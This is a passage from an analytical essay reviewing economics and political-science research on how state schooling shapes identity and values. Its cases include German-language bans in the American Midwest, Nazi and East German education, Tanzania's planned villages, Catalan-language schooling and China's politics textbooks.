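In the last row, the minority ends up larger than it would have been without the ban. This requires parents to have a success rate at home above 0.40, and it isn't obvious why they would go that far. Losing the school gives them a reason to do more, since children no longer learn the culture there. But if the burden of trying rises with the square of the effort, these parents do best by responding as in the third row, where they make up for less than half of the loss. Fouka accepts that parents' efforts alone may be too weak to reverse a policy, and her version of the model adds the influence of friends. Being strongly German is more rewarding for a child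 whose friends are too, so each family's efforts make other families' efforts more worthwhile.

People other than parents can also resist. *Resisting education*, by Carvalho, Koyama and Williams, adds schools to the Bisin and Verdier model and examines which forms of resistance can weaken or reverse a policy. *Nation Building and AI*, by Fouka and Reich (2024), lists the options in this line of work as "dropping out", "tuning out" and "turning out", the last meaning open opposition. Its example of the last is Hong Kong in 2012, where protesters made the government shelve a new school subject called Moral and National Education.

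### Evidence that parents tried harder

The model predicts a stronger backlash in Indiana and Ohio from two German parents than from a German father with a non-German wife, since people who care most about their culture tend to marry within it. Fouka found this pattern in the names that sons gave their own children. After the ban, sons of mixed couples chose slightly less German names, if anything, though the estimate is imprecise. But volunteering fell at least as much among these sons as among those with two German parents. That is hard to explain by what happened at home, and resentment of the ban itself might explain it better.

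The model also predicts a stronger reaction where the minority is small, because a child there has fewer German adults to copy. The effect on names was larger in counties with a smaller share of Germans, as predicted. It was also larger in counties with many Lutherans, whose churches were strongly committed to the German language and to running their own schools.

The most direct evidence comes from the yearbooks of the Missouri Synod, one of the largest Lutheran bodies in the country. Fouka compared figures from 1916, before the bans, with figures from 1921 and found that Sunday-school attendance rose more in Indiana and Ohio than in neighbouring states. She found no sign that the churches themselves had reacted to the bans by changing the share of services they held in German. In Ohio, supplementary schools that taught German and religion outside the ordinary school day also spread after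 the war, and the ban did not apply to them.

Fouka takes this to mean that parents were replacing what the schools had stopped teaching. The evidence fits this reading but is fairly thin, with only totals for a handful of states at two dates. Parents may have sent their children to Sunday school mostly for religious instruction, which church schools had previously given in German.

Fouka could rule out worse schooling as the cause of the backlash, because boys affected by the ban stayed at school slightly longer than they otherwise would have. Those with two German parents may have earned about 12% less as adults, which would suggest that keeping a German identity was costly, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

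Parents' efforts did not save the language. Most church schools never went back to teaching in German after 1923, and the number of high-school pupils studying it never recovered. Buchheit's *German Language Shift in the Nebraska District of the Missouri Synod* describes how English replaced German in the synod's schools, Sunday schools and ordinary worship. Much the same happened in Sweden's Tornedalen, where people came to speak Swedish despite a mild backlash against the Swedish-only schools. Keeping a language is harder than choosing a name like Franz, because a family chooses a name once but needs other people to speak the language with every day.

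### Alsace and Lorraine

The effects of the four-year ban were still visible two decades later. Alsace and Lorraine, two regions in eastern France, allow a test over a much longer period. Germany annexed most of Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871. France recovered the territory after the First World War, lost it again in 1940 and regained it at the end of the Second World War. People on the annexed side of the 1871 border therefore had far more experience of governments that wanted to change their nationality than people a few kilometres away who had stayed French.

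*The origins of common identity* (Dehdari and Gehring, 2022) compares municipalities on either side of that border, much as Blanc and Kubo compared French villages with populations just above and below 500. Dehdari and Gehring argue that the border's exact position was nearly accidental, so nearby places should otherwise be alike. They find that places with more negative experiences of nation-states have a stronger regional identity in the short, medium and long run. People there also want the region to make more of its own decisions.

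This is the best evidence that repression can have lasting effects on identity. It is weaker evidence about the effects of schools, because the annexed places went through war, occupation and repression together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Dehdari and Gehring think regional organizations did much to keep the identity alive. If so, the identity did not depend only on what parents told their children, since an organization can recruit people whose own families had forgotten the grievance.

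### Islamic schools in Indonesia

In the 1970s Indonesia's secular government built public primary schools on a massive scale. It did not force Muslims to give up their own schools, yet the programme seems to have made people more religious. In *Religion, Education, and the State*, Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx used administrative records to study how Islamic schools responded.

The Islamic schools competed by raising money through informal local taxes and opening in new areas. They also organized themselves more like ordinary schools while adding more religion to their lessons. Pupils still moved towards state schools at primary level. But children who finish primary school often want to continue, and Islamic secondary schools met much of the new demand that the state's primary schools had created. Religious education therefore increased overall.

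Electoral support for the government also fell where it had built more schools. In the long run, people who had been children during the expansion came to care more about religion than about national identity. Muslims are a large majority in Indonesia, so this response to the government's schools cannot have come from the fear of disappearing that drives small minorities in the Bisin and Verdier model. In the model's terms, the Islamic schools raised the majority's success rate, dⱼ, without parents having to try harder at home.

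In their chapter of *La fabrique d'une nation*, Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx argue that the success of a mass schooling reform depends largely on how far the state can push out religious schools or control them. They contrast France with Belgium, where liberal governments also tried to make schooling secular. The attempts set off two political crises, known as the School Wars, in 1879–1884 and 1950–1959, and ended in a compromise that left Catholic and state schools side by side.

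### Backlash, no effect and assimilation

In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka (2023) counts the policies of nineteenth-century France and of Catalonia after 1983 as successes. She judges that the American English-only laws had no effect, and that Prussia's treatment of the Poles and the secularization of Turkish schools provoked backlash. Fouka and Reich attribute these different outcomes to the strength of people's existing identity, the penalties for resisting and the rewards for complying.

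The evidence for the first of these factors is good because it includes comparisons within a single policy. Lutheran counties in Indiana and Ohio reacted more than other counties under the same law. Fouka also cites Sakalli's finding that after Turkey's secular reforms of the 1920s, devout parents gave their children more religious names and educational attainment fell. When Turkey expanded Islamic schools in the 1970s, more girls from religious families enrolled, and women did better at school and at work. These families had apparently objected to the secular content rather than to education itself.

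It is much less clear how penalties affected resistance. Fouka contrasts the punishments in French schools with the looser approach in the United States, where states often did little to enforce school attendance laws and parents could switch to private schools. This could explain why resistance was easier in America. However, the Poles resisted even though Prussia's government was hardly lenient towards them, and in Alsace and Lorraine harsher treatment was associated with a stronger regional identity. Strict enforcement probably works when it closes off alternatives and backfires when it mainly gives people a grievance, but nobody has tested this directly.

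Rewards explain more of the cases. In France, the language used in schools was becoming more useful every year. The bans in Indiana and Ohio gave German-Americans, most of whom already needed English, no new reason to learn it, and made school feel hostile to their families. The English-only laws offered no new reward either, but most did not single out one group for punishment, and most immigrants seem to have carried on as before.

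The cases are so few and so different that almost any short list of factors would fit them reasonably well. Still, the people who resisted also had other schools to turn to. Prussian Catholics had private schools, German Lutherans had Sunday schools and Indonesian Muslims had Islamic secondary schools. In each case, people could see what the state was trying to teach their children and decide that they did not want it.

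## Schooling under dictatorship and what outlived it, 1933 to today

The Nazi government left parents far fewer ways to avoid or counter the state's lessons than Prussia or Ohio had. It banned rival youth organizations in 1933 and worked racial ideology into every school subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes an arithmetic exercise that gave the number of Jews in Germany and asked what percentage of the population were "aliens". Boys could join the junior branch of the Hitler Youth at ten, and according to the news site The Insider, a 1939 decree made membership compulsory for all "racially suitable" children. The regime fell in 1945, but many of its pupils lived long enough to answer surveys about Jews half a century later.

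### Antisemitism by decade of birth

In 1996 and 2006, interviewers for the German General Social Survey asked seven questions about Jews. Four were whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly responsible for their own persecution, exploited their status as victims, and should have equal rights. The others were whether people felt ashamed of German crimes against Jews, and how they would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) analysed the answers of 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, across 264 towns and cities. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 the most hostile.

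Their broad measure is a person's average score on the seven questions. They also counted "committed" antisemites, people who scored 6 or 7 on all three questions about influence, responsibility and exploitation. About 4% of the sample met this definition. The figure was about 10% among people born in the 1930s, more than double the rate among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s, and about 3% among people born after 1950.

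People born before 1930 were even older but had lower rates, so old age cannot easily explain this peak. After adjusting for education, sex and several other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that the rate was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The gap was 3.9 points when they compared the 1930s group only with others born before 1950.

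The average moved much less. On the broad measure, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than the rest. That is an effect size (d) of about 0.3, or a little under 0.2 if the comparison is limited to people born before 1950. A modest shift in everyone's views can greatly enlarge a small extreme group. If views follow a bell curve and 3.6% of people lie beyond some line, moving everyone 0.3 standard deviations in that direction puts nearly 7% beyond it. The actual figure was above 9%, so Nazi rule may also have pushed some children much further than others.

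The height of the peak depends somewhat on where one divides the decades. An earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), grouped people by birth year into ten-year bands centred on 1920, 1930 and 1940. It found about 7% committed antisemites across all three, slightly less than twice the rate among people born later. The last band includes people who were babies when the war ended. They can hardly have learned antisemitism at school, so their parents seem a likelier source.

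Even in the group born in the 1930s, the youngest were only about six in 1945, and anyone born after the spring of 1935 was too young for the Hitler Youth's junior branch. Voigtländer and Voth reply that even preschool children favour their own group and dislike others, and they cite a former Hitler Youth leader's memoir about the nationalism he absorbed at five and six. This makes an early effect believable but doesn't show that it came from lessons.

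### Schools, radio and earlier prejudice

Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organizations more than radio or film, based on a comparison between towns. The extra antisemitism among people who grew up under the Nazis was no greater in towns with more radio sets and cinema seats, as it should have been if broadcasts and films were the main cause. It also didn't vary with the local number of Nazi party members. Schools and the Hitler Youth, by contrast, taught the same ideology everywhere.

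This is an argument by elimination, and it has two weak points. Nazi schooling did not vary from town to town, so nobody can measure its effect by comparing towns. The survey also recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006, not where they had grown up. People who had moved blur the comparison, which would make radio look less important than it was.

The same blurring makes another of their findings more impressive. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties ran for the German parliament on little except hostility to Jews. In the third of places where they had done worst, just over 2% of people surveyed a century later were committed antisemites. In the third where they had done best, nearly 8% were. Growing up under the Nazis also made a bigger difference in the second group of places. For someone born in the 1930s, the estimates imply:

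extra chance of being a committed antisemite = 4.3 + 0.40v

Here v is the antisemitic parties' average share of the local vote before the First World War, in per cent, and the result is in percentage points. Growing up under the Nazis added 4.3 points in a town where these parties had won no votes, and 8.3 points in a town where they had won 10%. Among people born in other decades, the same 10% vote was associated with a rise of only about 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

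Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what they already believe. Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that children in these towns heard the same antisemitic message at home and in the street as at school, whereas German-speaking families in Ohio worked against what the public school taught.

The 2012 paper found the reverse in places with many left-wing voters. It estimated that growing up under the Nazis raised a person's score on the broad measure by 0.57 points where Communists and Social Democrats had won no votes in the 1920s, and by 0.13 points less for every ten percentage points of the local vote they had won. At the average left-wing share of 17%, the rise was 0.35 points. In the most left-wing towns, where the share reached about 35%, it was only 0.1 points and not statistically distinguishable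 from zero. Left-wing parents could not choose a different kind of school, but they and their neighbours could evidently still contradict what the schools taught.

### Men born in the 1920s

Voigtländer and Voth find higher average scores on the broad measure among both men and women born in the 1920s, who spent their teens under Nazi rule. Only the women were unusually likely to be committed antisemites, though one would expect the same of the men.

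Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men died in the war. Many had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, whose losses were especially heavy. To test this, they looked at places with more antisemitic activity in the 1920s and 1930s, such as attacks on synagogues and letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In these places, fewer men born in the 1920s had survived to be surveyed.

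The explanation is plausible, and the result for women supports it because far fewer of them fought. But it came only after an unexpected result, and years at the front or in a prison camp might also have changed what some men believed. If the deaths fully explain the result, the survey understates how many fanatics the regime produced, and no later survey can include the men who died.

### East Germans and the state

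Eastern Germany went from Nazi rule to Soviet occupation, and from 1949 it was a communist state for four decades. At reunification in 1990, East Germans came under West German institutions almost at once. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, used reunification to study whether communism had changed what people wanted from government.

They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to answer that only or mostly the state should provide it. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the question.

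Two possible reasons for the gap are indoctrination and people growing used to a state that provided nearly everything. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary from the US economics research organization NBER, attributes about a third of the gap to self-interest, because communism had left the East poorer and more dependent on redistribution. But East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the two sides would take another 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations, to agree.

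The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. This supports the idea that living under communism caused the gap, but it counts against school as the main route. Many East Germans born before 1946 had started school under the Nazis, and some had finished before the communist state existed. Their views must have formed largely in adulthood, at work and in dealings with officials. Under the formative-years hypothesis, the gap should have been largest among people whose whole childhood was communist.

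Some of the gap may have causes other than life under communism. The two regions already differed before the division, and the many people who left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 probably differed from those who stayed. The first of these surveys also came seven years after reunification, by which time many East Germans had lost their jobs. Economics Observatory notes that policies on currency conversion, privatization and welfare appear to have backfired in those years. Allowing for regional unemployment shrinks the estimated 1997 gap by roughly a quarter to a third.

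*Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* isolates the effect of schooling much better. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella (2016) used the rule that East German children who turned six by 31 May started school that September, while those with later birthdays waited a year. So among people born in the same year, those born by 31 May had received one more year of socialist schooling when the system changed. Nearly 14% of lessons in grades 7 to 10 went to subjects devoted to socialism, and teachers discouraged argument throughout.

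Comparing people with these birthdays to West Germans with the same birthdays removes the effect of starting school younger. An extra year of socialist schooling made people less likely to earn a university degree. Among men born from 1974 to 1977, it also lowered working hours and the chance of having a job. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella suggest that the new lessons encouraged initiative. These are effects on careers, though, and a man may work fewer hours without caring less about achievement.

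### Whether East and West converged

The German Socio-Economic Panel repeated its questions in 2017, twenty-seven years after reunification. East Germans were still more in favour of state provision on all five, and the gap was closing much more slowly than before:

| Who should be provided for | Outlook if the 2002–2017 pace continued |
|---|---|
| The unemployed | Gap closes by 2025 |
| The sick | 98 more years |
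| The old | 144 more years |
| People who need care | 208 more years |
| Families | No further convergence |

These figures are not forecasts, because a slightly different estimate of such slow change would give a very different date. The gap on the sick, for example, was 9.8 points in 2017 and had narrowed by 1.5 points in fifteen years, or 0.1 a year. At that pace, it would take 98 years to close. The figures do show that the original estimate of 20 to 40 years was too optimistic for most of the questions, because it assumed that the quick progress of the late 1990s would continue.

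The panel also followed 2,327 people through all three surveys. The views of East and West Germans in this group moved closer together on most questions between 1997 and 2002, but showed no clear further movement after that. The gap in views on the unemployed narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among the people followed throughout. Most of the later convergence therefore came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults' attitudes mostly stay settled, although the earlier convergence suggests that a change of regime can unsettle them for a while. West Germans contributed to the convergence by becoming more favourable to state provision on all five questions between 1997 and 2017.

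Even among people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with at least one East German parent leaned more towards state provision for families. They also seemed to favour it more for the old, though that evidence is weaker. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once parents' origins were taken into account. This suggests that the views came from parents rather than from schools or friends, but the comparison included fewer than 900 people.

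Other surveys found more convergence. In 1990, 1996 and 2006, the International Social Survey Programme asked about the role of the state and found that East and West were converging quickly, with no gap among the young. Thirty-five years after the Wall fell, Gallup found that public opinion in the two regions was converging considerably more than diverging. These results need not contradict the 2017 figures, since Gallup looked at opinion in general and people can agree on most things while disagreeing about who should pay for child support.

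A sense of being East German has also lasted. In a 2025 government report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, two-thirds of East German millennials say it still matters whether someone comes from the East or the West, while most young West Germans think it doesn't. This identity may owe more to what happened after 1990 than to communist schools, which were trying to produce socialists rather than "Ossis", a colloquial term for East Germans.

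### Education under democracies and autocracies

Two regimes in one country are a narrow basis for a general rule. Diwan and Vartanova (2018), in *Does Education Indoctrinate?*, looked for such a rule in surveys of about 300,000 people in 96 countries. They scored respondents from 0 to 1 on respect for authority, commitment to democracy and civic action, which they defined as willingness to sign petitions, join boycotts or demonstrate. Of the three, respect for authority is closest to a value in Schwartz's sense, because one of the two questions used to measure it was whether children should learn obedience.

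More educated people were more active and less deferential under every type of regime, but the difference was larger in democracies. A university education was associated with 0.18 more civic action in democracies and 0.10 more elsewhere, and with 0.10 less respect for authority in democracies and 0.07 less in autocracies. Fear could explain part of the difference between regimes, since graduates in an autocracy have good jobs to lose if they protest.

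To separate fear from schooling, Diwan and Vartanova turned to 34 countries that had moved from autocracy to democracy. Everyone surveyed there now lived under the same government, but some had been 18 to 23 under the old regime and others under the new one. Their model was, in simplified form:

value = a + b × education + g × cohort + h × (education × cohort)

The variable "cohort" is 1 for people who reached that age at least six years after the change, which allows time for new lessons, and 0 for those who reached it under autocracy. The coefficient g is the difference between the two cohorts among people with little education, and h is the additional difference among educated people. We should see a large g if living under a dictatorship shaped everyone, and a large h if the effect came from schooling.

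Diwan and Vartanova found little difference among people with little education. Among the educated, those who had studied under democracy were more politically active and, in some comparisons, less respectful of authority and more committed to democracy. They conclude that schooling shapes political values more than general propaganda does, which agrees with Voigtländer and Voth's result on radio.

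East Germany's admissions system suggests another explanation. To enter the schools that led to university, pupils needed good grades and a statement on their political involvement and loyalty, which the head teacher wrote with help from the official youth movement. If other autocracies screened pupils this way, their graduates would be more conservative even if the lessons had changed nobody's mind. Diwan and Vartanova checked their results in countries with mass education, which reduces the problem of rich families monopolizing universities but does not address political screening.

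The two studies also differ on the age at which values form. West Germans born in the 1930s turned 18 after the war, so Diwan and Vartanova's method would count them as mostly shaped by democracy. Yet their generation has the most committed antisemites. Racial hatred may take hold earlier than views about protest and government, which mean little to a seven-year-old.

The German cases therefore generalize only in part. Twenty-one of the 34 countries were in eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, so the evidence comes largely from the end of communism. Diwan and Vartanova had only 17 countries for the opposite change, from democracy to autocracy. The one clear difference there was that educated people who had studied under democracy remained more committed to it.

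### What survived and in whom

None of these studies can measure what fraction of the original effect survived, because nobody surveyed the same people while the regimes were in power. A few earlier polls suggest that much of it disappeared. American surveys in 1946 classed almost 40% of Germans as antisemites, nearly half of them "hard-core". Surveys in 1996 and 2006, which asked different questions, classed 4% as committed antisemites. In South Korea, people educated under the dictatorship were markedly more respectful of authority in a poll taken before democratization than in polls afterwards. Diwan and Vartanova call this a "reset". Because of it, later surveys understate the old schools' original effect.

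Nazi antisemitism still had an effect more than fifty years later in one generation, whose rate of committed antisemitism was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. About nine in ten people in that generation did not meet the definition of committed antisemitism, but the difference is still striking because German institutions had spent those decades working against antisemitism. On four of the five questions about state provision, more than half of the East–West gap of 1997 remained twenty years later.

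Families and neighbours probably supplied the reinforcement that the state no longer did. Towns with unusually many committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s also had more among those born after 1975, even allowing for how the towns had voted before 1914. The way the occupying powers dealt with former Nazis after 1945 may have mattered too:

| Zone of occupation | Committed antisemites in 1996 and 2006 |
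|---|---|
| French | 7.6% |
| American | 6.7% |
| British | 3.9% |
| Soviet | 3.0% |

Voigtländer and Voth (2012) argue that the Americans caused resentment by investigating so many ordinary people, while the British concentrated on powerful officials. The difference between the British and American zones remained near their shared border and after adjustment for earlier voting. Still, the comparison covers a handful of regions with different histories, and the figure for the Soviet zone also reflects forty years of communist rule.

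The largest uncertainty is how much of this came from school. A child born in Germany in 1932 had Nazi teachers, but also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation before turning 14, often with a father at the front or dead. East Germans had socialist lessons, but also a guaranteed job and a state that ran almost everything. When a dictatorship falls, all of this changes at once. Researchers have a much better chance of isolating the effect of the lessons when a government stays in power and replaces only its textbooks.

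## Nation-building and new textbooks, 1967 to the 2010s

Governments that stay in power usually introduce new textbooks and lessons as part of a larger programme, which may also change the language of instruction or resettle whole districts. Researchers can then measure only the programme's overall effect.

### Tanzania's planned villages

Tanzania became independent in the 1960s with many ethnic groups and little history as a single country. In 1967 its president, Julius Nyerere, made *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood", the guiding idea of national policy. During the 1970s the government moved much of the rural population into planned villages, and within a few years more than 80% lived in them. State officials and elected village governments replaced the traditional authorities. The government also collectivized farming, took charge of the village schools and rewrote the curriculum to teach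 its political goals.

Local officials varied in how firmly they enforced resettlement, so some districts changed far more than others. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) compares people who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young for it, and checks whether the difference is larger in heavily resettled districts. The surveys date from about two decades after the policy ended.

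The effect was larger in the school-age group. For each additional standard deviation of resettlement, this group's identification with Tanzania over their ethnic group was 0.23 standard deviations stronger. On this estimate, going from a district with no planned villages to one where everybody lived in them would turn someone who felt more a member of their ethnic group into someone who felt more Tanzanian. Men in the school-age group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry a woman from another ethnic group for each additional standard deviation of resettlement. The marriage result is especially valuable because people can more easily give an interviewer a false answer about feeling Tanzanian than about whom they married.

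Resettlement alone seems to have done little to make people feel Tanzanian. In heavily resettled districts, people outside the school-age group felt no more Tanzanian than people elsewhere. The effect appeared only among those who had attended primary school while the policy was in force, and it was small among children who started after it ended, although they had schools too. Carlitz and colleagues therefore credit the political lessons. They also think that resettlement made the lessons more effective by breaking up the old village hierarchies, which might have taught children something different. But they cannot tell how much the lessons would have achieved without resettlement, because their method compares districts and cannot detect an effect that was equal in all of them.

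The lessons strengthened loyalty to the state more than trust between ethnic groups. People who had taken them respected state authority more, approved more of one-party rule and had more trust in institutions such as the state media. They were less inclined to demand that the government answer to voters. Trust between ethnic groups hardly changed, which is surprising given the interethnic marriages. Perhaps people cared less about a spouse's ethnic group but thought no better of strangers from other groups.

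Mozambique and Ethiopia also moved millions of people into villages. Sustained conflict followed in both countries, and their ruling parties fell. Carlitz and colleagues suggest that Tanzania avoided a widespread backlash because it combined resettlement with other measures. They may be right, but the three countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show it.

### Catalan in the schools of Catalonia

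Under the dictator Francisco Franco, schools in Catalonia, a region of north-eastern Spain, taught only in Spanish. In 1983 the new regional parliament passed a law that made Catalan the main language of instruction, with one abstention and no votes against. Spanish speakers were roughly half the population, unlike the small German minority in Ohio, and many came from families that had moved from elsewhere in Spain in the 1950s and 1960s.

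Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013), in *Education, Language and Identity*, used a 2001 survey that asked people to rate their identity on a five-step scale from "only Spanish" to "only Catalan". They estimated that each year of compulsory schooling under the new system raised a person's chance of feeling at least as Catalan as Spanish by more than two percentage points. The effect also seemed to hold for people whose families came from elsewhere. People with more years of this schooling were more likely to vote for parties that favoured Catalan interests.

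Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, dispute the finding. The amount of Catalan schooling available to people depended entirely on when they were born. Those born before 1970 had none during their compulsory years, those born from 1983 onwards had ten years, and those in between had one to eight. In a single survey, the people with the most Catalan schooling are therefore also the youngest, so a difference between them and older people could be due to age rather than schooling.

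Clots-Figueras and Masella separated the two by assuming that identity changes with age along a flexible curve (a fourth-order polynomial). When Caminal and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to the same data, the effect fell from 2.4 points a year to roughly zero. They also object to the measure of identity, because 87% of respondents felt at least as Catalan as Spanish. Someone who moved from "more Spanish than Catalan" to "equally both" would count as having gained a Catalan identity, even if they had only come to feel less Spanish.

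These criticisms are serious, but the original effect reappeared in one of the critics' own checks. The estimate rose to 3.0 points when they used their preferred controls and left out the oldest people and those who had moved to Catalonia after early childhood. The 2001 survey probably cannot settle the question.

Their new evidence comes from repeated surveys between 2014 and 2020, with 18,081 respondents. Some people in these surveys were born in the same year but answered at different ages, which makes age and schooling easier to separate. Each year of Catalan schooling lowered the chance of feeling "only Catalan" by 0.5 percentage points. Ten years would lower it by 5 points, from 38% among people who had none. There was no detectable overall effect on support for independence or on which language people considered their own. However, these averages conceal a difference between two groups:

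| Effect of each year of Catalan schooling, in percentage points | Native Catalan speakers | Native Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Feels "only Catalan" | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Considers Catalan their own language | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Supports independence | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Among native Spanish speakers with no Catalan schooling, 15% felt only Catalan, so a fall of 9 percentage points over ten years would be large. Caminal and colleagues interpret it as a possible backlash. The reform did improve Spanish speakers' Catalan, so, as in Tornedalen, people learned the school's language without adopting the identity that went with it.

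Other things besides schooling changed for these birth cohorts. For instance, the same law led to a Catalan-language television channel. People of the same ages who moved to Catalonia after finishing school showed no significant pattern, which somewhat reduces this concern. The timing of the surveys may matter more. By 2014, support for independence had risen from a historical 15–20% to almost half the population, and during these years Spain jailed several Catalan leaders. A Spanish speaker who had been comfortable with a partly Catalan identity in 2001 might have rejected it by then.

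Family background mattered far more than school in whether people felt only Catalan. Native Spanish speakers were about 30 percentage points less likely to feel this way than native Catalan speakers, even after allowing for where their parents were born. The Basque Country introduced bilingual schooling in the same year as Catalonia but let parents choose the language of instruction. An earlier comparison of the two regions found that schooling had an effect on identity in Catalonia but found none in the Basque Country. This difference would be good evidence that compulsion matters if the Catalan result were more secure.

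### China's new politics textbooks

China came much closer to changing only what pupils read. Between 2004 and 2010 it replaced the textbooks used in senior high school, the three years before university. Every senior high school pupil takes a politics course, which the government openly uses for "moral and ideological education". The chair of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook called the task "an act at the state level" and expected the book to influence a whole generation.

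Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, read the government's plans alongside the old and new books and identified five kinds of attitude that it wanted to change. The number of times certain terms appeared gives a rough idea of how much effort went into each:

| What the government wanted | Term | Old books | New books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in officials and the law | Rule of law | 0 | 10 |
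| Support for China's form of democracy | Election | 2 | 120 |
| Doubts about unrestrained markets | Market economy | 208 | 67 |
| An identity that unites Han Chinese and minorities | Chinese ethnic group | 1 | 100 |
| Concern for the environment | Environmental protection | 0 | 4 |

The new books taught pupils how to vote for village heads and local congresses, but also that taking part in politics without the Communist Party's leadership leads to disorder. Pupils read that state-owned companies support the economy like the pillars of a skyscraper, and that markets left alone waste resources and widen the gap between rich and poor.

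Four provinces introduced the new books in 2004, and others followed each year until the last five did so in 2010. Only Shanghai was left out. Pupils who entered high school in the year of the change used the new books for all three years, while those one year ahead kept the old ones until they graduated. The university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, tested each group on the books it had used, so no pupils studied from both sets.

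In spring 2013 Cantoni and colleagues emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, which admits top scorers from across the country, and 1,954 completed the survey. These students came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. In 13 of the provinces, some students had used the old textbooks and others the new ones. The team could compare the two groups within each province, then subtract the difference between students from the same entry years in provinces where the textbooks had not changed.

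Provinces waited to adopt the books until they had trained teachers, and richer provinces tended to go first, so the timing was not random. But a false result would require something else to have changed pupils' attitudes in the same province between the same two entry years. This is unlikely, because students who had entered high school two or more years before the change had much the same views as the last group to use the old books. Views then jumped with the first group to use the new ones.

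The government had also wanted teachers to rely less on memorization, which could by itself have changed students' attitudes. However, students who used the old books and those who used the new ones described their lessons in much the same way. About 94% of students picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used, so the new books evidently reached classrooms on schedule.

### Which views moved

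The table gives each effect as a d, and a positive number means the effect was in the direction the government wanted. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the books had no effect. The stricter p-value takes into account that students from the same province may resemble each other across years.

| Attitude | Effect (d) | p-value | Stricter p-value |
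|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government institutions | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Doubts about ordinary people's political judgement | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Scepticism about markets | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sense of unity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
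| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Cantoni and colleagues write that the stricter test does not change their conclusions, but this slightly overstates how well the results hold up. Several p-values rise just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result on people's political judgement becomes quite doubtful. The effect on seeing China as democratic also shrinks by almost half if the analysis allows each province its own trend in attitudes. The result on trust is still convincing. Trust rose in all six government institutions they asked about, from the central government to the police, but not in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations or people in general.

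The size of these effects can also be measured by the persuasion rate, the share of people who hold a view because of the books among all those who would not otherwise have held it. For example, without the new books, about 64% of the students would have been sceptical of markets and 36% would not. The books raised the share of sceptics by 8.7 percentage points, so they persuaded 8.7 out of every 36, or 24%. The median rate across all the questions was only 8%, though more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. In an article for VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research, the same team had put the persuasion rate at around 20%, based on an earlier draft.

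The new books had much less effect on students' sense of identity, even though the government gave the subject attention. The term for a common Chinese ethnic group appeared once in the old books and a hundred times in the new ones. The books also failed to shift views on the environment, but this result is less informative, because they contained very little about it and students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

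A likely reason for the contrast is that sixteen-year-olds have little experience of courts or provincial governments, so they can get much of what they know about them from a textbook, but they have had years to form a view of whether they are Chinese. Students who had used the new books were also more likely to know that elections for village heads and local congresses existed. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be new information, selected to make the government look good.

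The results on China's minorities are particularly uncertain. Han students who had used the new books were 5 points more willing to marry someone from another ethnic group but trusted minorities slightly less, and both differences could easily be due to chance given how many questions the survey asked. The VoxEU article adds that minority students who had used the new books did not see themselves differently. But only about 160 students, or about 8% of the sample, belonged to a minority, so the survey could have detected only a very large change. These students were also probably far from typical, because they had reached the country's most prestigious university through the Chinese school system.

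### Beliefs or exam answers

These students had spent three years learning the right answers for an exam that would shape their careers. They might have kept giving those answers without believing them.

Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from existing social surveys, and students had never been asked in an exam how much they trusted the government. Their replies also did not cluster on a correct answer, as one would expect if they had been repeating one. The most common rating for local government was 3 out of 5 with both the old and the new books, but with the new ones fewer students chose 1, 2 or 3, and the share who chose 4 rose by almost 12 percentage points. Students were also not afraid to be critical, since 65% gave local government 3 or less.

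Pupils who specialized in science provide a better test because they studied the same politics books, but the subject counted for much less in their exam. Their views moved about as much as everyone else's, except on markets, where the effect was no longer statistically significant. This also makes it less likely that the new exam simply helped more pupils who already agreed with the books to gain admission.

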